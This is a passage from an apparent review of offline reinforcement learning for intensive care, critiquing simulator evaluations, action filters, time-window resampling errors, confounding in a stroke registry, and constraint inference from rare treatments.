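where h is the width over which the model averages similar records, ζ measures smoothness and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The exponent 28 comes from the 13 features before treatment, the 13 afterwards and the two doses. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the second term falls to 0.1 only with about 80 billion records. The training set had fewer than 230,000 steps. A larger h needs fewer records but averages over patients who are less alike. The theorem describes how the error would shrink with unlimited data, but it provides little assurance for a dataset of this size.

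### How mortality fell by 78% in a simulator

To estimate mortality, Yan and colleagues started from real test patients and let each agent choose the treatment. The simulator supplied each next condition from similar recorded cases until the patient died or the time limit passed. Under the best agent, 1.38% of simulated patients died, compared with 6.32% under the doctors, a reduction of 78%.

| Agent | Trained in the simulator | Mortality without guardian | Mortality with guardian |
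|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | No | 4.86% | 5.53% |
| Variant of conservative Q-learning | No | 4.81% | 5.17% |
| Reward only | Yes | No estimate | 2.32% |
| Reward and physiological costs | Yes | No estimate | 1.38% |

The two agents with the lowest mortality had trained in the same kind of simulator later used to evaluate them. If the simulator wrongly shows that a treatment prevents deaths, an agent can learn to rely on that treatment, and the same error then improves its score. The guardian does not remove this problem, because a simulator can also be wrong about familiar patients. For the two agents that learned directly from the records, estimated mortality was slightly higher with the guardian than without it.

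The doctors' figure may not be comparable either. Only the agents' figures come with a spread across five runs, which suggests that the doctors' figure came straight from the records. A fairer test would also run an imitation of the doctors through the simulator, preferably a simulator built from another hospital's data.

The 51% increase in reward is also hard to interpret. The reward is based on 1 divided by the SOFA score, so a fall from 2 to 1 counts 66 times as much as a fall from 12 to 11. Most of the increase could come from patients who were already nearly well.

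### Small steps on a ventilator

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, restricted changes from the current treatment. Using data from 1,118 Dutch COVID-19 admissions, they trained agents to choose two ventilator settings every hour: the share of oxygen in the inhaled air and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. Too little of either deprives the body of oxygen. Too much oxygen can damage the lungs, and too much pressure can reduce the heart's output.

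Their filter lets the agent move at most one level up or down in oxygen or pressure from the current setting, like a king in chess. The agent may recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient is not on a ventilator, any setting is allowed. The agent picks the permitted option with the highest estimated value.

The filter blocks large jumps whatever the reward, but sometimes a patient needs one. If a patient's blood oxygen collapses, a doctor may go straight from 40% oxygen to 100%, while the filter allows only a move to the next level in the first hour. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' choices can therefore be better than the filtered policy's. The filter also allows gradual drift. PEEP has four levels, so an agent can move from the lowest to the highest in three hours.

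The researchers applied the filter after training, so the learned value of a small increase may depend on a large increase an hour later that the filter will block. Training with the filter in place would make the values reflect only the moves the filter allows.

The researchers trained 69,120 networks and evaluated each with and without the filter, giving 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 performed well in off-policy evaluation. They then changed the weighting between short-term rewards, such as better oxygenation, and final outcomes, such as survival. Under the new weightings, 44% of the policies that had performed well no longer did. This test can reject policies that depend on one arbitrary weighting, but it cannot detect an error common to all the weightings, such as confounding in the records.

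One model ranked in the top tenth by score and made clinically reasonable recommendations, but inspection showed that it gave unusually low values to a PEEP of 10 to 14 combined with 80–100% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues thought this bias might rule out clinical use. The filter would not have detected it, because a model can avoid one setting without making a large jump.

They also propose alerting doctors when the model estimates a much higher value for its own choice than for the doctor's. A model with this bias would raise alerts about doctors who correctly used the setting it undervalues, so experts have to inspect the model before it is used for alerts. This inspection takes a lot of their time, so the researchers first used the numerical tests to narrow the field to 100 models.

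### Common errors and rare improvements

A restriction based on records can preserve doctors' common errors, as can a penalty for departing from their practice. In about 54% of Festor's cases, doctors left a MAP below 55 untreated. BCQ would permit this because it was the most common choice, and a density threshold would probably permit it too. A filter on dose changes would let the agent keep the vasopressor at zero indefinitely.

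The same restrictions can exclude better treatment. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of strategies beyond observed practice. Short time steps can make even ordinary treatment look unsupported. Suppose 100 patients could each spend up to 24 hours on norepinephrine alone, and doctors start vasopressin in 31 of them after five hours. That makes 31 starts in about 1,800 hourly decisions, or 1.7%. Under BCQ with τ = 0.3, the OVISS agent could start the drug only in states where doctors did so at least 23% of the time. Nearly a third of patients received the drug, but the restriction would block most starts because each patient can start it only once.

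Restricting an agent to treatments doctors have used rules out fewer improvements when doctors' decisions vary more. Doctors treated low blood pressure in about 46% of Festor's cases, so an agent could treat every such patient and still choose only actions found in the records. A hand-written penalty for low pressure would push it to do so, if the state included blood pressure. But if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, the restriction will also exclude the correction, and a designer would need evidence from outside the records to justify relaxing it.

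## How timing errors and confounding in records distort learned policies

Restrictions, rewards and constraints drawn from records all depend on knowing what doctors saw before they acted. Converting a hospital chart into regular time steps can change what the record shows they saw. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data into fixed intervals. Only three had tested a policy on patients in a prospective trial, while 45 had evaluated policies only on past records.

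### Treating a pressure that is already normal

When a program divides records into fixed windows, like the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, it is easy to mistakenly pair a state with an action from the same window. Some of the state's measurements may have been taken after the treatment began, so the state may already include the treatment's effect. Tang and colleagues reported this error in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026.

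In the invented example below, a patient's MAP falls shortly before hour 4, and a nurse starts norepinephrine just after it.

| Window | Last MAP in the window (mmHg) | Norepinephrine in the window (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–4 | 52 | 0 |
| Hours 4–8 | 68 | 0.20 |
| Hours 8–12 | 70 | 0.20 |
| Hours 12–16 | 71 | 0 |

If the program pairs the two figures in each row, an agent that imitates the nurse learns to leave a MAP of 52 untreated and to treat a MAP of 68. An agent that learns from outcomes is also misled, because the pressure rises from 52 to 68 between the first two states and the program attributes the rise to the action paired with 52, which was to give nothing. Starting the drug appears to raise the pressure by only 2.

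Pairing each state with the treatment from the next window corrects this error. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), if state k summarises the window from tₖ to tₖ₊₁, action k is the treatment given from tₖ₊₁ to tₖ₊₂. In the example, the doses are then 0.20 at a MAP of 52, 0.20 at 68 and zero at 70, and the rise to 68 follows the start of the drug.

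Inverse reinforcement learning on the uncorrected pairs would wrongly infer that doctors value the drug at normal pressure and see little reason to give it at low pressure. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning could even infer a rule against treating low pressure, since doctors would seem to avoid a treatment that the reward favours. The timing error could also inflate counts of unsafe care. If the pressures and doses in Festor's data came from the same windows, some of the 54% of low readings that doctors left untreated may come from patients whose treatment began minutes later.

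### Reactions that fall inside one window

The correction works if doctors respond in the window after the one with the abnormal reading. In intensive care they often respond sooner. Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions. Staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They lowered or stopped insulin after a low reading in 2,049 cases, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

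When the reading and the response fall in the same window, the corrected pairing reverses their order. It matches the new insulin rate with glucose from the previous window, so the high reading that prompted the change appears to result from it. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs and was more common with wider windows. A simple calculation gives similar figures, with two events 14 minutes apart sharing a one-hour window about 77% of the time and a four-hour window about 94% of the time.

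The same reversal could affect vasopressors. Suppose a patient's MAP is 72 until hour 4 and falls to 52 at 4:30, and the nurse starts norepinephrine five minutes later. The corrected pairing attaches the dose to the MAP of 72, so the agent again learns to treat normal pressure. If the average MAP for hours 4 to 8 is 66, the drug also appears to have lowered the pressure. To avoid both errors, the dataset must keep the time of each decision and describe the patient's state just before it.

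The reversal makes doctors appear to cause the conditions they were treating. They seem to raise insulin when glucose is normal, and high glucose seems to follow. A reward inferred from these records on the assumption that the doctors acted competently may therefore not penalize high glucose.

Averaging can also hide brief episodes of low glucose, and a constraint inferred from the averaged data cannot include a rule against low glucose if no low readings remain.

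### Insulin agents trained on resampled data

Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial to measure the effect on treatment, using 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. The simulator advanced in ten-minute steps, but each insulin decision applied for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. A partly trained agent, at about 70–80% of its best performance, stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and produced ten million steps of treatment data.

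The researchers made several versions of these data. The first kept the original decision times, the second treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and the others averaged the data over two or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded treatment, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are designed to improve on that treatment while staying close to the data.

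Keeping the original times requires a semi-Markov decision process, in which a decision can last for any number of time steps. The training target becomes

r + γ^Δt × V(next state),

where Δt is the length of the decision and r is the discounted reward collected while it lasts. With γ = 0.99 per ten-minute step, the value of the next state counts for 0.99 after a ten-minute decision and about 0.89 after a two-hour one.

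| Training data | Result in the simulator | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | CQL and IQL clearly beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute decisions | Only IQL beat the clinician, by a modest amount | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour averages | No agent beat the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour averages | Every agent did worse than the clinician | Far too high |

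Agents trained on four-hour averages scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original data. A random policy scores zero on this scale, so a 60% lower score does not mean that patients spent 60% less time at a healthy glucose level.

The retrospective test was fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a network to predict the total reward of a fixed policy from recorded steps. For the averaged data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the agents achieved. It overestimated the returns because it was trained on the same averaged records as the agents. If those records wrongly show that a dose works well, the agent chooses the dose and FQE predicts a high return for it. Testing on different patients does not help if researchers have averaged those patients' records in the same way.

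Behavioural cloning provides the closest evidence on learning from demonstrations. When it was trained on averaged data, nearly every simulated run ended early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL. Frost and colleagues did not test methods that infer rewards or constraints, but those methods start from the same pairs of states and treatments, so they would be fitted to behaviour that the simulated clinician never showed.

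Splitting decisions into ten-minute steps distorts the demonstrations in a different way. A two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, eleven of which are to leave the rate alone. The agent learns to expect another chance to adjust the dose in ten minutes, but its choice may stay in force for two hours. An inferred constraint could encode that clinicians avoid changing the dose, although nobody made a decision in most of those steps.

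The loss may be larger or smaller in hospitals. Decision times in the simulator did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas hospital staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The agents also received only glucose, insulin, food intake and the time of day, so averaging may have reduced their performance more than it would for an agent with dozens of measurements.

### One-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps in sepsis

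Sun and Tang compared step lengths on 18,377 MIMIC-III sepsis stays, using the corrected pairing for every comparison. They trained policies with BCQ, which excludes treatments that doctors rarely gave. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so without discounting, a policy's value is equivalent to a survival percentage. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.1.

To compare policies fairly, they also tested each one on data with the other step lengths. On hourly data, for example, a four-hour policy repeats its choice for four steps. The table gives the results on hourly test data for policies that used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour.

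| Step used in training | Importance sampling (95% interval) | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 96.9 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.1 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 93.4 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The estimates support this only weakly, because their intervals overlap and each estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 or fewer of roughly 2,750 test patients. On four-hour test data, policies trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps were almost indistinguishable. The ranking of step lengths also changed when a neural network estimated the doctors' behaviour during training.

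Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because a policy has more chances to differ from the doctors' decisions. In the validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with hourly ones. The test records were also divided into fixed windows, so these estimates may miss the kind of error that appeared in the insulin simulator. The stronger argument for short steps is still that vasopressors act within minutes.

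A constraint inferred at one step length can allow much faster dose increases when applied at a shorter one. Suppose doctors raise norepinephrine by 0.05 µg/kg/min each hour. Records divided into four-hour steps show increases of 0.20 µg/kg/min per step, and a program may learn that this is acceptable. An agent that makes hourly decisions under the same limit could raise the dose by 0.80 µg/kg/min in four hours. Sun and Tang scaled their fluid levels to the length of the step, and a limit on dose changes needs a similar adjustment.

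### Apparent gains in a stroke registry

Accurate timing does not remove confounding by indication. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) demonstrated this with a Korean registry of 129,033 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients treated after a 2018 guideline update. An agent chose among six drug strategies, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

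The reward used the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which rates disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

−mRS/6 − 0.3 × [death] + 0.1 × [mRS of 0 or 1].

A second version of the reward subtracted 0.2 if the patient's neurological condition worsened markedly within 72 hours. When evaluated with FQE, the agent appeared to beat the doctors under both versions. Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded the agent only for the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction.

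| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Disability and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both minus prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

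Two invented patients show what the subtraction does. A patient with a severe stroke has a predicted mRS of 4.5 and ends at 4. The original reward is −0.67, but the new one is +0.08 because the patient did better than predicted. A patient with a mild stroke has a predicted mRS of 0.5 and ends at 1. The original reward is −0.07, far above the first patient's, but the new one is −0.08 because this patient did worse than predicted. The original reward therefore makes whatever treatment mild patients tend to receive look good.

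Rhee tested the adjustments separately and together to find out which part of the reward produced the gain. The upper right figure below follows from the average effect reported in the study.

| | Early worsening as recorded | Early worsening minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Disability as recorded** | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| **Disability minus prediction** | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting disability alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than eliminating the gain. Rhee reports this drop as 218.6% of the overall change. The percentage exceeds 100 because also adjusting early worsening raised the estimate by 0.0090, although that increase was not statistically significant.

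In the three-month comparison, the adjusted reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, so the adjustment alone may not explain the result. In the one-year comparison, the two rewards differ only in whether the program subtracts the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome, and the gain still disappears.

A perfect evaluation would give the same gain with or without subtracting the prediction. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it lowers the agent's value and the doctors' value by the same amount. The estimate could change because the FQE network failed to separate severity from the effect of treatment, or because the agent's 421 features left out information about severity that the prediction model's 743 features included. In both cases the original gain is not evidence of better treatment,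 though some of what Rhee calls confounding may be ordinary fitting error.

The E-value, a standard check for hidden confounding, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result, so it does not test for severity that the researcher has recorded and built into the reward. The E-value was 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101. Rhee's version also divides the gain by its standard error before converting it to a risk ratio, so a gain worth 6% of one mRS point becomes a risk ratio of about 9.4. The high E-value therefore reflects the precision of the estimate more than the size of the effect.

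Any benefit was also small in other analyses. The apparent benefit of a method that modelled each treatment's outcomes directly, without reinforcement learning, fell by 75% after the same adjustment. Among 32,583 patients, no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in repeat strokes. Rhee estimates that the prediction model may have absorbed up to 27% of a real treatment effect, but correcting for this raises the gain only from 0.0033 to 0.0045, or 2.7% of an mRS point.

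Confounding also produced a false pattern among hospitals. Those whose doctors disagreed more with the agent seemed to have more to gain from it, with a correlation of −0.50 between agreement and gain. After full adjustment, the correlation was −0.03. A health service that acted on the first figure might have pressed those hospitals to change their practice for no reason.

The same test applies to inferred rewards. The reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries closely tracked survival. Subtracting the outcome predicted at admission would show how much of that reward reflects how ill patients were when they arrived. Fang and colleagues could make the same adjustment before using high reward values to label records as unsafe, since a high value may just reflect mild illness.

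This adjustment would remove less of the confounding in sepsis than in stroke. In the stroke data, 98.3% of the features were the same at both decisions, so one prediction at the start covered nearly all the features used at both. A septic patient's condition changes by the hour, and doctors respond to changes that a prediction at admission can't include.

### How little recorded doses help to predict

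An agent that learns from records has to estimate how a patient would have done on a different dose. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) tested whether the recorded doses contain enough information for this. The study used about two million hourly steps from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital American database eICU. Its models predicted how three measures of illness, including the SOFA score, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours.

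Some models learned from the fluids and vasopressors that patients received during those hours, while others learned from data in which every dose was replaced by the average. Both kinds were about equally accurate. The researchers then gave the models false doses at test time, setting every dose to zero or shuffling the real doses among patients. The prediction error changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and less than 0.05 for the other two measures.

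If doctors always gave the same dose to patients in the same state, the doses would add nothing to the prediction. To test this, Park and colleagues trained other models to predict the doses, and these did poorly, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead. Doctors' treatment did vary, but this made no measurable difference to the predicted course of illness. The researchers suggest that a range of doses may work about equally well, that unrecorded differences between patients may matter more, or that their models failed to use the doses properly.

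Careful dosing can also hide a drug's effect. Suppose one patient needs 0.1 µg/kg/min to reach a MAP of 65, another needs 0.4, and the doctor gives each the right amount. Both end at 65, so the dose does not predict the resulting pressure, although both patients would deteriorate without the drug. Park and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that vasopressors don't work. But an agent trained in a simulator built from such a model could learn that withholding them is harmless.

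If a model predicts the same effect for every dose, constraint inference treats doctors' ordinary preferences as safety rules. Suppose doctors give a low dose to 70 patients in 100, a medium dose to 29 and a high dose to one. If the known reward is the same for all three, the program predicts that doctors will choose each dose a third of the time. The Constraint Transformer's formula then gives the medium dose a cost of 0.59 and the high dose a cost of 0.99. The medium dose may be just as safe as the low one, but the program attributes its less frequent use to a safety rule because the model includes no other explanation.

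### What records can show about rare treatments

The effect of a treatment that doctors seldom gave is largely an assumption. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, only 2,238 of 17,825 combinations of state and action occurred often enough to estimate their results, or about three of the 25 actions per state. By default, the software gives the other actions the average result of the common ones, but it can instead treat them as fatal.

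*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculates how much this choice matters. The last column below gives the highest survival rate consistent with the data if rare actions might be better than common ones.

| Policy | Survival if rare actions are fatal | Survival if they are average | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common actions | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
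| BCQ, common actions only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, any action | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Random treatment is almost as good as the clinicians' care under the default assumption, but it kills nearly everyone under the fatal one. We cannot tell from the records which assumption is closer to the truth, so Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. The best policy in the table fails this test against the clinicians because its lowest possible value, 87.5%, is below their 89.2%.

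Across 50 simulated datasets, only 6.6% of the comparisons involving rare actions passed. The share rises to 46.3% if the researchers assume that rare actions are no better than the average of the common ones, but falls back to 24.9% if they allow rare actions even a tenth of the largest possible extra benefit.

These ranges cover only the missing treatments. Alif's team also tested the method on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they used the exact effects of common actions, all 152,237 conclusions about which policy was better were correct. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, about 11% of the conclusions were wrong. In another test, hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the share of wrong conclusions from 7.5% to 43.7%. So missing information about patients can invalidate a comparison even between policies that use only common treatments.

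Rare treatments are also a normal part of care. In the benchmark, the clinician policy gives at least one rare action to 47.6% of patients. Alif and colleagues caution that a treatment is not unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it.

An inferred constraint can depend entirely on what the designer assumes about the outcomes of a rarely used treatment. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to five patients in 1,000 and a standard dose to the rest. If the designer assumes that both doses have the same result, the program explains the rarity of the high dose by inferring a rule against it, with a cost of about 0.99. If the designer instead assumes that the high dose is harmful and lowers the reward by 5.3 points, the reward alone predicts five uses in 1,000, and the inferred cost is zero.
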